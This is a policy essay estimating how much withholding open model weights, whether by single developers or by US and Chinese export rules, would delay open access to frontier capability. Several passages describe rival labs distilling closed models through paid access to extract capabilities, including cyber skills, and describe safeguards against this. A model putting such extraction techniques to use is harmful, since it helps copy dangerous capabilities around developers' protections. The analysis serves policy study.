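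This is conjecture. It fits the scores, but so does the simpler explanation that open models fall further behind on any hard task with many steps. GLM-5.3 is also evidence against it. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic says that Zhipu extracted cyber capabilities from leading American models to build GLM-5.3, which American government evaluators rated the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. Zhipu did not immediately respond to the accusation, The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* reported. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* warns that harmless answers about coding and defence may teach a student model skills useful for attacks. If the conjecture is still right, a company could hold back one dangerous skill while selling access to the rest of the model.

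### Withholding weights and withholding access

If a company withholds a model's weights but sells access to it, rivals can start distilling the model on the first day of sales. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's distillation campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic had kept the model to itself for three months, MiniMax could not have started distilling it until three months later. Papers, departing staff and the knowledge that such a model was possible would still have reached rivals in the meantime.

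Companies can also limit distillation without stopping it entirely. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* reported that new safeguards had cut the data distillers collect by around 90–99%, while Claude stayed on sale. The safeguards mainly protect Claude's reasoning. The figures come from Anthropic's internal evaluations, and the company doesn't know how long the protection will last, as Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs* points out.

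Even a cut that large may leave enough data to be useful. A 90% cut to Lambert's estimate of 150 to 400 billion tokens would leave 15 to 40 billion, at least about as much as Olmo 3's whole set of worked examples. A 99% cut would leave 1.5 to 4 billion, and DeepSeek needed about four billion to train the Qwen student models. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic counts only reasoning tokens and Lambert counted all tokens, but it suggests that cutting the data by 90% would reduce its benefit by much less than 90%.

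OpenAI researchers trained two copies of one student model on a teacher model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy saw the teacher's exact reasoning, and the other saw only what customers see, including summaries of the reasoning. After the first round of training, the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better on cyber tests. After further reinforcement learning, it was ahead only when both copies could use the most computing power tested, and it fell behind with less, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. OpenAI still concludes that hiding the reasoning can limit what a student learns. But a student can evidently learn much of the same material from the visible answers, which a company can't hide from paying customers.

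The surest way to close the route is not to sell general access. A company can admit only selected customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview, or offer the model only inside its own products. Lambert doubts that any leading laboratory will risk withholding general access for long, because developers expect to build on these models. Florian Brand, his co-host, expects the very best models to become steadily less accessible.

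Kevin Xu, an investor who visited most of the leading Chinese labs, thinks restricted releases would be only "a temporary setback" for some of them. In Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, he explains that independent companies such as Moonshot and MiniMax distil because they lack good data, while Alibaba, ByteDance and Xiaomi can draw on data from their other businesses. China has no developed industry selling expert-written training data, but Xu thinks one would appear quickly if the labs needed it.

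A controlled experiment could measure how much delay withheld access adds. Researchers would train copies of one base model on answers from different sources (a closed frontier model, the best open model and the base model itself), then put each copy through the same reinforcement learning. The difference in the compute each copy needed to reach the same score on private tests could then replace "several-fold" in the formula. Brand doubts that a company distilling without permission would publish such a comparison, since it would reveal how the company got its data. OpenAI and Anthropic own suitable teacher models and could run the experiment themselves. OpenAI's experiment came close, but it compared two kinds of access and didn't test having none.

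Release dates will also provide some evidence. If Xu is right, Anthropic's safeguards should slow Moonshot and MiniMax more than Alibaba, although the comparison will be harder to interpret if Alibaba also distils on an industrial scale, as the American agencies claim. Kimi K3.1 Pro can't test this prediction, because Moonshot released its weights only weeks after Anthropic announced the safeguards and had probably collected most of the training data before the announcement. Analysts could also check whether open developers take longer to match models with restricted access than models on general sale. They would have to allow for the size of each advance, because companies tend to restrict the models that have improved most, and those would take longer to match anyway.

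## What withholding adds when other open weights exist

When a rival's release ends the delay from withholding a model, the delay is the time between when the owner would have published it and when the next equally capable open model comes out. For most of the leading open models of 2026, this was about a month or less, because several developers were publishing models of nearly equal capability. Withholding all the leading models would have caused a delay of several months.

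### One model at a time

Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights on 27 July, the day it had promised, according to Chang's *Moonshot AI opens Kimi K3 weights, challenging US closed-model economics* (2026). Z.ai published GLM-5.3 around 28 August, after postponing it by two weeks, and Xiaomi published MiMo-V2.6-Pro around 22 September. Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its own model on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, against 45 for GLM-5.3 and 44 for Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026).

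If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3 private, the public would have waited 32 days for GLM-5.3. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, supports treating the two models as equals. GLM-5.3 beats Kimi K3 on five of the eight tests for which the card lists a score for every model, though Z.ai ran most of these tests itself.

The delay from withholding GLM-5.3 would have depended on how close a substitute has to be. Kimi K3 was already public and scored only one point lower, so if one point doesn't matter, withholding GLM-5.3 would have added no delay. If the substitute must score at least as high, the public would have waited 25 days for MiMo-V2.6-Pro.

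Scores also depend on the edition of the index. Kimi K3 scored 57 at its launch, according to Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026), and 44 two months later, because the tests had changed. According to the version history in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company added two demanding tests in September, removed an easier one and replaced two others, then changed the mix again in October. The November scores below come from Artificial Analysis' *开放权重模型比较*, a comparison of open-weight models.

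| Model | Weights public | July (v4.1) | September (v4.3) | Mid-November (v5.0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 27 July | 57 | 44 | Not listed |
| GLM-5.3 | About 28 August | – | 45 | 32 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | About 22 September | – | 46.3 | 30 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 17 October, going by its version number | – | – | 33 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November | – | – | 46 |
| Mistral Large 4 | First week of November | – | – | 26 |

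MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored above GLM-5.3 in September but below it in November, so on the November scores it no longer counts as an equal under the strict rule. The wait for a substitute would then have lasted 50 days, until DeepSeek's October update. Withholding GLM-5.3's weights would therefore have added no delay, 25 days or 50 days, depending on which edition of the scores is used and whether a near match is good enough.

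Withholding one model's weights sometimes adds only days of delay. In April, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Xiaomi's MiMo V2.5 Pro both scored 54, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 52. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) notes that all three had come out in the same week.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is the exception. Moonshot offered it as a paid service from 23 October, as Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports, and published the weights on 4 November. Two weeks later it was still 13 points ahead of the next open model. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* also ranks models on a separate Progress Index, which estimates general ability from all the company's tests. On 20 November, Kimi K3.1 Pro led that index with 341 points, and Tencent's Hy4 was second with 327.

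If no other open model had matched Kimi K3.1 Pro by 1 December, withholding its weights would already have delayed open access to that level of capability by 27 days. The eventual delay could be about four months. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from 1 September, and if the next open developer takes the typical six months to catch up, it will reach that level around the start of March 2027. That date may be too early, because the six-month figure describes the fastest open developer, which this calculation excludes.

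A general capability score can also be the wrong measure of what a release adds. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build attacks on Chrome's JavaScript software, Z.ai reports 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 32.2% for Kimi K3. Epoch AI still ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on its cyber index in October, after Xiaomi had matched it on general capability. Withholding GLM-5.3 would therefore have delayed open-weight access to its level of cyber capability by more than a month.

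The stronger models of November may not have ended that wait, because their developers had tried to limit what they could do. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training and says the final model solves 81% of the problems on one hard cyber test, against 90.5% for an unrestricted version. Tencent removed material that teaches cyberattacks from Hy4's training data, according to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?*

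### Several models at once

If Moonshot, Z.ai and Xiaomi had all withheld their summer models, the first open model certain to match Kimi K3 would have been DeepSeek's update of 17 October, a delay of 82 days from 27 July. The delay could have been shorter, because Alibaba had promised in July to publish a 2.4-trillion-parameter version of Qwen3.8. That model is only five points behind GLM-5.3 on the Progress Index, close enough to count as a match for Kimi K3 under a looser standard.

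A restriction on these three models would still have left the public with a stronger model than Mistral Large 4. PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier* reports that Mistral Large 4's weights were released in the same week as those of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and DeepSeek's stronger model was available by then. Mistral's model would be the best one left only if the restriction covered far more developers.

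If every Chinese developer had stopped publishing on 27 July, the best open model in mid-November would have been Inkling 2 Small, from the American start-up Thinking Machines. It scored 31, one point behind GLM-5.3. Kimi K3 has no score on that edition, but it was one point behind GLM-5.3 in September, so Inkling 2 Small may be about its equal. If so, the delay would have been at most 113 days.

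It is doubtful, however, that Inkling 2 Small matches Kimi K3. Chinese models take the top twelve places among large open models on the Progress Index, and Inkling 2 Small isn't among them. If it falls short of Kimi K3, or if Thinking Machines had also withheld it, the best model left would have been Mistral Large 4, which was six points behind GLM-5.3. In that case, no remaining model would have matched Kimi K3 by mid-November.

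| Withheld | First open model at about the same level | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | GLM-5.3 | 32 days |
| GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3, or MiMo-V2.6-Pro or DeepSeek's update under the strict rule | None, 25 days or 50 days |
| Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and MiMo-V2.6-Pro | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | 82 days for Kimi K3's level |
| All Chinese models from 27 July | Inkling 2 Small, if it is an equal | At most 113 days |
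| All Chinese models and Inkling 2 Small | None by 17 November | More than 113 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | None by 20 November | Perhaps four months |

Most of the benefit of withholding weights comes from restricting the last developers near the top who still release them. Below Kimi K3.1 Pro, eight Chinese developers had models within ten points of each other on the Progress Index. If a restriction stopped seven of them from releasing weights, the public would still have the eighth developer's model, which scored close to the other seven.

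### Whether the releases are independent

Laboratories build on each other's work, but these delay estimates assume that everyone else would have published the same models on the same days. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reports that Z.ai's GLM-5 uses DeepSeek's sparse attention technique, which saves computing power on long texts. According to Counterpoint Research, Thinking Machines says its first model, Inkling, largely follows the design of DeepSeek-V3, and that its post-training started from synthetic data generated by Kimi K2.5.

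DeepSeek described both designs in papers, so only the text from Kimi K2.5 depended on access to a model. Thinking Machines might have bought the text through Moonshot's paid service, but a developer with the weights can generate as much as its own chips allow without needing Moonshot's permission for each request. Moonshot published Kimi K3 with a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). Rivals would still have these if Moonshot withheld only the weights.

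Published weights also take time to benefit other models. Inkling debuted in July, more than five months after Kimi K2.5's release. GLM-5.3 came too soon after Kimi K3 to have benefited much from it, since Z.ai's model card includes an outside evaluator's result dated 14 August, 18 days after Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights. Withholding one model's weights therefore probably has little effect on the next rival release and more on the generation after it.

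The delay could add up if developers withheld one model after another. Suppose a new generation takes six months and losing access to rivals' weights adds 10%. The first generation would be 18 days late, and after four generations, or two years, the total delay would be 73 days. That is more than twice the delay from withholding Kimi K3 once. The 10% is an assumption, though, and the true figure could be much smaller, because old weights remain available and a developer can learn from its own models.

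Releases may also affect when rivals publish. Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 right after Kimi K3. On 4 November, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights and Tencent announced Hy4, and Baidu published a base model the next day. The companies may have been racing each other, in which case withholding one company's weights could lead the others to release later. Or they may have had similar schedules. Axios noted that Kimi K3 launched just before a major AI conference in Shanghai.

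Withholding one model's weights could also bring a rival's release forward. Counterpoint Research describes open weights as a distribution strategy for Chinese companies, which use them to attract developers and sell cloud services. If one company stops releasing weights, the others have more customers to win. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that in July, models from five different Chinese developers held the top five places by usage on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. OpenAI's refusal to publish its largest GPT-2 model similarly provoked the Brown University replica.

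The estimate of 32 days for Kimi K3 is therefore fairly safe, but the estimates for larger groups are less safe. The 113-day maximum assumes that Thinking Machines would have produced Inkling 2 Small on time without any new Chinese weights. If Thinking Machines had relied on them as much as it did for the first Inkling, the delay could have been longer.

### Weights already published

Any restriction is also limited by the models people have already downloaded, which developers can keep improving. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. The GLM-5.3 weights came out 73 days after the GLM-5.2 weights.

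| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 46.2 | 66.9 |
| AutomationBench, office software workflows | 26.2 | 48.2 |
| ExploitBench, building browser attacks | 24.4 | 54.4 |
| ExploitGym, attacks built within two hours (of 869) | 29 | 105 |
| GDPval-AA, professional work (rating) | 1,508 | 1,769 |

Artificial Analysis measured the last row, so Z.ai's own tests aren't the only evidence of the improvement. On the usual Elo scale, a lead of 261 points means judges would prefer GLM-5.3's work about four times in five.

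If a government had stopped Z.ai from publishing GLM-5.3, anyone could still have downloaded GLM-5.2 and trained it further. They would have skipped pretraining, which normally accounts for most of the compute that makes a replica slow to build. But they would have needed training environments like Z.ai's and enough chips to run reinforcement learning on a model with 753 billion parameters.

Few outsiders seem to do further training on models as large as GLM-5.3. Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, lists 37 compressed versions of it, which run on less hardware, but only three versions that someone has trained further. Alibaba's Qwen family, which includes many small models, has more than 113,000 derivatives. A large improvement to a model of GLM-5.3's size is therefore most likely to come from another well-funded laboratory or from the original developer, as when Moonshot built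 K2.7 Code on its own K2.6.

Users can also get better results from published weights without training them further. When Z.ai let models work on ExploitGym for six hours instead of two, GLM-5.3 solved 130 tasks instead of 105, and Kimi K3 solved 70 instead of 36. Longer runs cost more, but anyone who can run the model can pay for them.

A ban on new weights would therefore slow the progress of open models but not stop it. Each base model presumably has a limit beyond which more post-training helps little, but nobody knows where it is. Z.ai writes that GLM-5.3's cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" as it scaled up post-training. A regulator deciding which published weights are safe to leave alone could easily make the same mistake.

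### The marginal-risk argument

The existence of other open models is the basis of an influential argument for publishing weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set it out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argue that one should judge an open model by its marginal risk, measured against closed models and older technologies such as search engines. The argument has four premises:

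1. A release increases harm only if it lets people do something they could not already do, or makes it easier or cheaper.
2. What people can already do includes anything possible with existing open models, paid services and ordinary tools.
3. If an equally capable model is already available for download, publishing another adds little.
4. Restrictions have costs, so a government should impose one only with evidence that the release adds a substantial risk.

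Kapoor and colleagues assess marginal risk by choosing a specific threat, then asking how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work. They look for evidence that open models make the threat worse, consider how easily defenders could respond, and state the uncertainties. They found that research in 2024 was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

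The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications, took a similar approach that July in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, considering marginal benefits as well as marginal risks. It found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out future restrictions. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if necessary.

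These findings were about the models of 2024, so we can infer little from them about the risk from GLM-5.3. The reasoning still applies, but the comparison in the third premise has to use the capability that could cause the harm. An assessor who compared only general scores would have found GLM-5.3 one point ahead of Kimi K3 and concluded that it added almost nothing, although it was 22 points ahead on ExploitBench.

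A second model can also make a capability much easier to use. DeepSeek's October update has 552 billion parameters, compared with Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion, so it can run on far less hardware. Even if the two were equally capable, DeepSeek's release would have given more people access to that capability.

The fourth premise is that whoever wants to restrict a model bears the burden of proof. That is reasonable when a mistake can be corrected later, but publishing weights can't be undone. The amount of evidence to demand therefore depends on how bad the worst plausible misuse would be and on what would be lost by waiting.

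### When every developer points to the others

The main objection to judging releases this way is that it can excuse every developer. In the summer of 2026, Moonshot could have said withholding Kimi K3 would gain only 32 days, until GLM-5.3. Under the strict rule, with September's scores, Z.ai could have said withholding GLM-5.3 would gain 25 days. Xiaomi could also have claimed 25 days, until DeepSeek's update. Each statement is roughly true, but if all three companies had held back, the public would have waited 82 days for a model at Kimi K3's level, the sum of the three delays.

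Each company's share also depends on what the others do. If Z.ai and Xiaomi had already decided to withhold their models, Moonshot's decision would have determined whether the public waited those 82 days.

A related problem arises when each model is only slightly more dangerous than the last. The best ExploitBench score among GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 rose from 24% to 32% in July and 54% in August. Kimi K3 might have seemed a small step up from GLM-5.2. But once it was public, it became the baseline for GLM-5.3, so an assessor who compared each model only with its latest predecessor would never have considered the full 30-point rise.

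OpenAI made this kind of comparison when it published gpt-oss in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They found that it might slightly increase the biological capability available from open models but did not substantially advance it. This finding contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish. The next developer can then include gpt-oss in its own baseline.

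Defenders of the marginal approach can reply that the excuse is often correct. If Z.ai was going to publish anyway, Moonshot's restraint would have added only a month of delay. One can accept this and still favour a restriction that binds all the companies, because the same calculation applied to their joint decision gives a marginal effect of 82 days.

Another response is to compare every new model with a fixed baseline, such as what was public on a chosen date. An assessor who used June 2026 would have seen the whole rise on ExploitBench. But a fixed baseline gradually becomes outdated. By September, GLM-5.3 was already public, so withholding a similar model would have protected people very little. A fixed baseline is more useful for deciding when the total risk has become too high than for judging one more release.

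A developer who argues that its model adds nothing for attackers, because rivals have published equally good ones, should apply the same reasoning to the model's benefits. If Kimi K3 already gives researchers and companies most of what GLM-5.3 offers, they lose little when GLM-5.3 is withheld. To claim consistently that everyone else would lose a great deal without its model, the developer would have to show that the model is better for legitimate work than for misuse, or that it makes legitimate work much cheaper.

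Moonshot could not have justified releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro by arguing that open models already had similar general capability, because none was close. Cyber capability is harder to judge, since Moonshot had removed the relevant training data and GLM-5.3 was already public. An assessor would have to run both models on the same private cyber tests, then measure how much of the missing cyber skill further training could restore to Kimi K3.1 Pro.

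## Which restrictions would buy weeks, months or years

The length of the delay depends mainly on which developers remain free to publish weights. A single developer can delay the open frontier by a few weeks if it waits to release its model. The United States acting alone can delay it by almost nothing, because the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. China alone could delay it by about four months, and the two countries together by at least seven. A delay of years would require limits on chips or research as well as on weights.

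### One developer waits

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model it had trained to find security flaws, in mid-August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that the company wanted time to test and strengthen its safeguards. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities, more than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Z.ai also warned organisations about flaws in their systems before it published.

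The postponement delayed cyber capability by the full two weeks, because no other open model came close to GLM-5.3's score on ExploitBench. It barely delayed general capability, since Kimi K3 was already public and only one point behind.

Z.ai could have withheld GLM-5.3's weights for longer before a rival's model made the delay pointless. Xiaomi matched GLM-5.3's general score around 22 September, 39 days after the announcement. Epoch AI still ranked GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models in cyber capability in October, so a delay of nearly seven weeks would probably have kept that level of cyber capability out of open-weight models.

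A company can postpone a release without any law, and the length of the delay is certain because the company sets both dates. But postponements are voluntary and usually short, and Z.ai acknowledged that it couldn't control how people modified or used the model after release.

A company can also choose never to release a model's weights, and Alibaba has so far withheld those of its latest flagship Qwen model. The delay then lasts until a rival releases the weights of an equally capable model. That would have taken 32 days for Kimi K3 and might take four months for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

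### American controls

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Transformer's *New AI export controls have leaked. Here’s what you need to know* describes an earlier draft, in which officials warned that models of this size could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction. But the framework exempted published weights. It also tied its threshold to the strongest open model, so it stopped covering closed models that an open one had overtaken.

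The framework did not delay open access, because it restricted weights that their owners had no plan to publish and stopped applying to them once open models caught up. It might have made theft harder by keeping closed weights out of poorly secured foreign data centres, but it didn't last long enough for us to know. The Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the former White House official Chris McGuire says only that the administration isn't enforcing the Biden-era controls on models.

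On 12 June 2026 the same administration's Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its closed models Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone because it could not check every user's nationality in real time, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Treating access to a model as an export was legally new, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026).

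National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that Fable 5 returned on 1 July with extra safeguards, while Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved American institutions. The order withheld no weights, so it could delay an open model of equal capability only by interrupting distillation. That interruption lasted 19 days for Fable 5, but the delay was probably much shorter because rivals could keep distilling older models.

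An executive order of 2 June created a voluntary process for companies and the government to work together on releasing frontier models. It reportedly leaves out open models, and Tech Policy Press argues that the government's risk review should include them. If the review covered only American developers, it would do little to delay the strongest open-weight models. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* notes that these have come from Chinese laboratories since 2025.

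An American ban on publishing weights would have more effect on fully open models, because both Ai2 and NVIDIA are American. NVIDIA published Nemotron 3 Ultra on 4 June 2026, and IFM in Abu Dhabi published K2 Horizon, which had a similar score, on 3 September. Without Nemotron's weights, the public would have waited 91 days for a model of that level from a developer that publishes its data and code, or 165 days if K2 Horizon counts as fully open only from 16 November, when its developers described a complete release. Withholding Nemotron's weights would not have delayed the capability itself, because Chinese models already offered it.

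American officials have considered restricting Chinese weights inside the United States. The options include making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table", according to the legal site Lawfare. Tech Policy Press makes the best case for such a ban, arguing that most people get weights from a platform like Hugging Face or run the model on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and that American law reaches all of these companies. It also argues that a ban can be useful without stopping everyone, just as gun laws in many countries have improved public safety without disarming every criminal.

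That argument is sound for casual users and companies that obey the law, but restricting them doesn't produce the kind of delay that matters here. Anyone outside the United States could still download the file on the day of its release, and a determined American could get it from them. The comparison with guns is also imperfect, because a copied file can be copied again with almost no effort. Khawam similarly argues that export controls can work only at the right chokepoints. The best chokepoint is the developer's decision to publish, which the American government doesn't control in China.

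Legal and political objections would make a broad ban hard to adopt. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Meyers, Tridgell and Sharma (2026) ask whether a government could implement a ban and what it would mean for digital sovereignty. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but wants any licensing system to protect free speech either way. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would end open access by requiring developers to check who their users are, while doing little about domestic misuse.

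Industry opposition is strong too. Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) compares open weights to the open-source software that most of the internet depends on, and Lawfare reports that Nvidia, Meta and over 230 other companies and organisations signed it. The signatories have a commercial interest in open models, but Anthropic, which sells closed models and might gain from a ban, has said that it never advocated one. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalising open models at home would cede leadership in them to other countries, though at the open frontier this has largely happened without a ban.

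### China's draft export catalogue

China is the only country that could change how capable the best open-weight models are by acting alone. In July, its Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, with options as severe as barring public release, according to Reuters reporting summarised by CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank.

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. A developer would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model that meets any of three conditions:

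- it took at least 10²⁶ operations to train;
- it has at least two trillion parameters;
- it ranks in the global top ten.

According to ChinaTalk, core technology includes the weights, important checkpoints, source code, architecture and methods for efficient training. The draft therefore restricts more than the weights, though it exempts anything a developer has already made public.

The compute threshold would not yet have restricted any Chinese model. As of 20 October, the largest had taken about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, a fifth of the threshold. If Chinese training compute grew fivefold a year, the largest models would reach it in about a year. Only four Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, had crossed the size threshold of two trillion parameters. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) reports that Alibaba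 plans models of five to ten trillion parameters, and more models will cross the threshold if other developers follow. Developers could also stay just below it, since they choose how many parameters a model has.

The top-ten condition is by far the broadest. A model could qualify through overall performance, a specialised ability, worldwide usage, safety or training efficiency, and the draft doesn't specify whose ranking counts. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, well under the size threshold, but its cyber scores would probably have put it in some top ten.

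The delay depends heavily on which condition the ministry enforces. Refusing licences only to models above two trillion parameters would have kept Kimi K3's weights private, but GLM-5.3 would have replaced them 32 days later. Using the top-ten condition to refuse every leading model would have forced the public to rely on foreign developers.

It is less clear that the draft would delay public downloads at all. The exemption for public technology protects weights that people can already download, but a new model isn't public until its developer releases it, so new releases would depend on a simplified procedure. *The 'technology export barriers' label cannot be pinned on China* (2026), published in the state-run newspaper Global Times, says that open-source releases would get automatic licences, in effect "immediate approval upon filing". The law firm Akin is more cautious, writing in *New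 Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) that such licences "may be available" and that the scope of the controls remains unsettled.

If the procedure works as officials describe, a filing adds a few days at most. It also gives the ministry a record of each planned release and a chance to stop it. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Alex Colville of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute finds it unclear what immediate clearance would mean in practice. Colville also expects the new requirements to delay or prevent some partnerships with foreign cloud companies. These partnerships face more obstacles than downloads do because deploying a covered model on foreign servers would count as an export.

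The consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not appear to have adopted the draft by the start of December. Ding and Anderson still described it as a proposal on 17 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), published on 3 December, also described it as a proposal, though the firm may have written this before the consultation closed.

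One part of the announcement is already in force. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register with the ministry before exporting any of the listed technologies. The Chinese law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) gives licensing a model's weights for use abroad as an example of what they must register, and ChinaTalk thinks that part of the registration form may be aimed at open-source releases. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 12 days after it began selling access. The model had matched Claude Fable 5.1, so it would almost certainly have met the top-ten condition. Registration evidently didn't stop the strongest open-weight release of the year, though it may have delayed it by some days.

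The draft could even have brought releases forward. ChinaTalk points out that companies have an incentive to publish large models before the rule becomes final, because models released by then would be exempt. Both Kimi K3.1 Pro and Tencent's Hy4 came out during the consultation. They may have been due then anyway, but announcing a restriction months in advance risks speeding up releases at first.

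### If China stopped publishing

Two comparisons with American models suggest that the public would wait about four months for equally capable models if China refused licences to all its leading developers. Moonshot published Kimi K2.5 about four months before NVIDIA published Nemotron 3 Ultra, which had almost the same converted score. If Inkling 2 Small is really equal to Kimi K3, an American model matched Kimi K3 within 113 days of its release.

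That estimate is more likely to be too short than too long, because NVIDIA and Thinking Machines both built on Chinese models and would probably take longer without new ones. By November, Kimi K3.1 Pro had also opened a 15-point lead over Inkling 2 Small on Artificial Analysis' index.

If Chinese laboratories withheld their weights, American and European developers might publish stronger models sooner. Shivam describes the Nemotron Coalition, which NVIDIA formed in March with Mistral, Thinking Machines and others to build open frontier models with shared data and computing power. Without new Chinese models, the coalition would gain many users, but it could not replace the Chinese laboratories at once because its members would still have to train the models.

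The Commerce Ministry defends the draft as a precaution against people using AI to attack critical infrastructure and government systems. The case for it as a way to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities is that the leading open developers are based there.

The main reason to doubt that Beijing will use the power broadly is that open weights serve its own interests. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, explain that open weights help China compensate for a shortage of computing power and give its chipmakers a model to optimise for. They expect a tiered system in which developers release basic models freely, the government reviews frontier models and the most sensitive models stay in China. If a review took about as long as Z.ai's own, a frontier model might arrive only weeks late. One of the most sensitive models would stay unavailable abroad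 until a foreign developer published an equally capable one.

CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights* presents the draft as a potential shift in China's long support for open models. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing wants to make clear that it can cut off the supply, but isn't doing so now. The exemptions support her reading, because a government intent on ending public releases would be unlikely to offer to approve them automatically.

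### Both countries together

A joint restriction would also bind NVIDIA, Ai2 and Thinking Machines, which would otherwise fill much of the gap that Chinese developers left. Mistral in France, IFM in Abu Dhabi and the makers of Apertus in Switzerland would still be free to publish.

Kimi K2.5's level of capability first became openly available in early 2026. Without Chinese weights, the public would have waited about four months longer, until Nemotron 3 Ultra. Without American weights either, the wait would have been about seven months, until K2 Horizon. This assumes that nobody else outside the two countries would have reached that level sooner and that K2 Horizon equals the other two models, which is uncertain.

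Seven months is closer to a minimum than to a typical value. IFM relied heavily on model-generated text and would have had fewer strong models to generate it if both countries had withheld theirs.

The compute formula gives a longer wait. K2 Horizon took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to pretrain, if the largest model used the full shared dataset, while the largest Chinese models took about 2 × 10²⁵, nearly seven times as many. IFM could close this gap in seven months if the compute needed fell sixfold a year and its budget grew with the industry's. On a fixed budget it would need 13 months, or 18 if the compute needed fell only 3.5-fold a year. An estimated delay of seven to 18 months therefore seems reasonable, excluding training time.

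Developers might try to avoid a joint restriction by moving abroad. Manus, a Chinese AI company, had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025, but Chinese authorities still had the deal reversed. In ChinaTalk's reading, the new draft would write that precedent into the export rules. A company founded elsewhere would be harder to restrict, and if it recruited enough staff from American and Chinese laboratories, the delay could be shorter than the estimated 18 months.

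When China announced its draft, the two governments had made progress in dialogues on AI safety and on a way to notify each other of dangerous AI incidents, according to the Associated Press report in Boston 25 News' *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. That progress falls far short of an agreement to withhold weights. Both governments have used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold, but a joint rule at that level would not have blocked the publication of any Chinese model released by October. A useful agreement would need a lower threshold or a direct test of dangerous capabilities.

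### Adding limits on chips and research

Limits on chips slow the growth of a replicator's compute budget, while limits on research slow the fall in the compute it needs.

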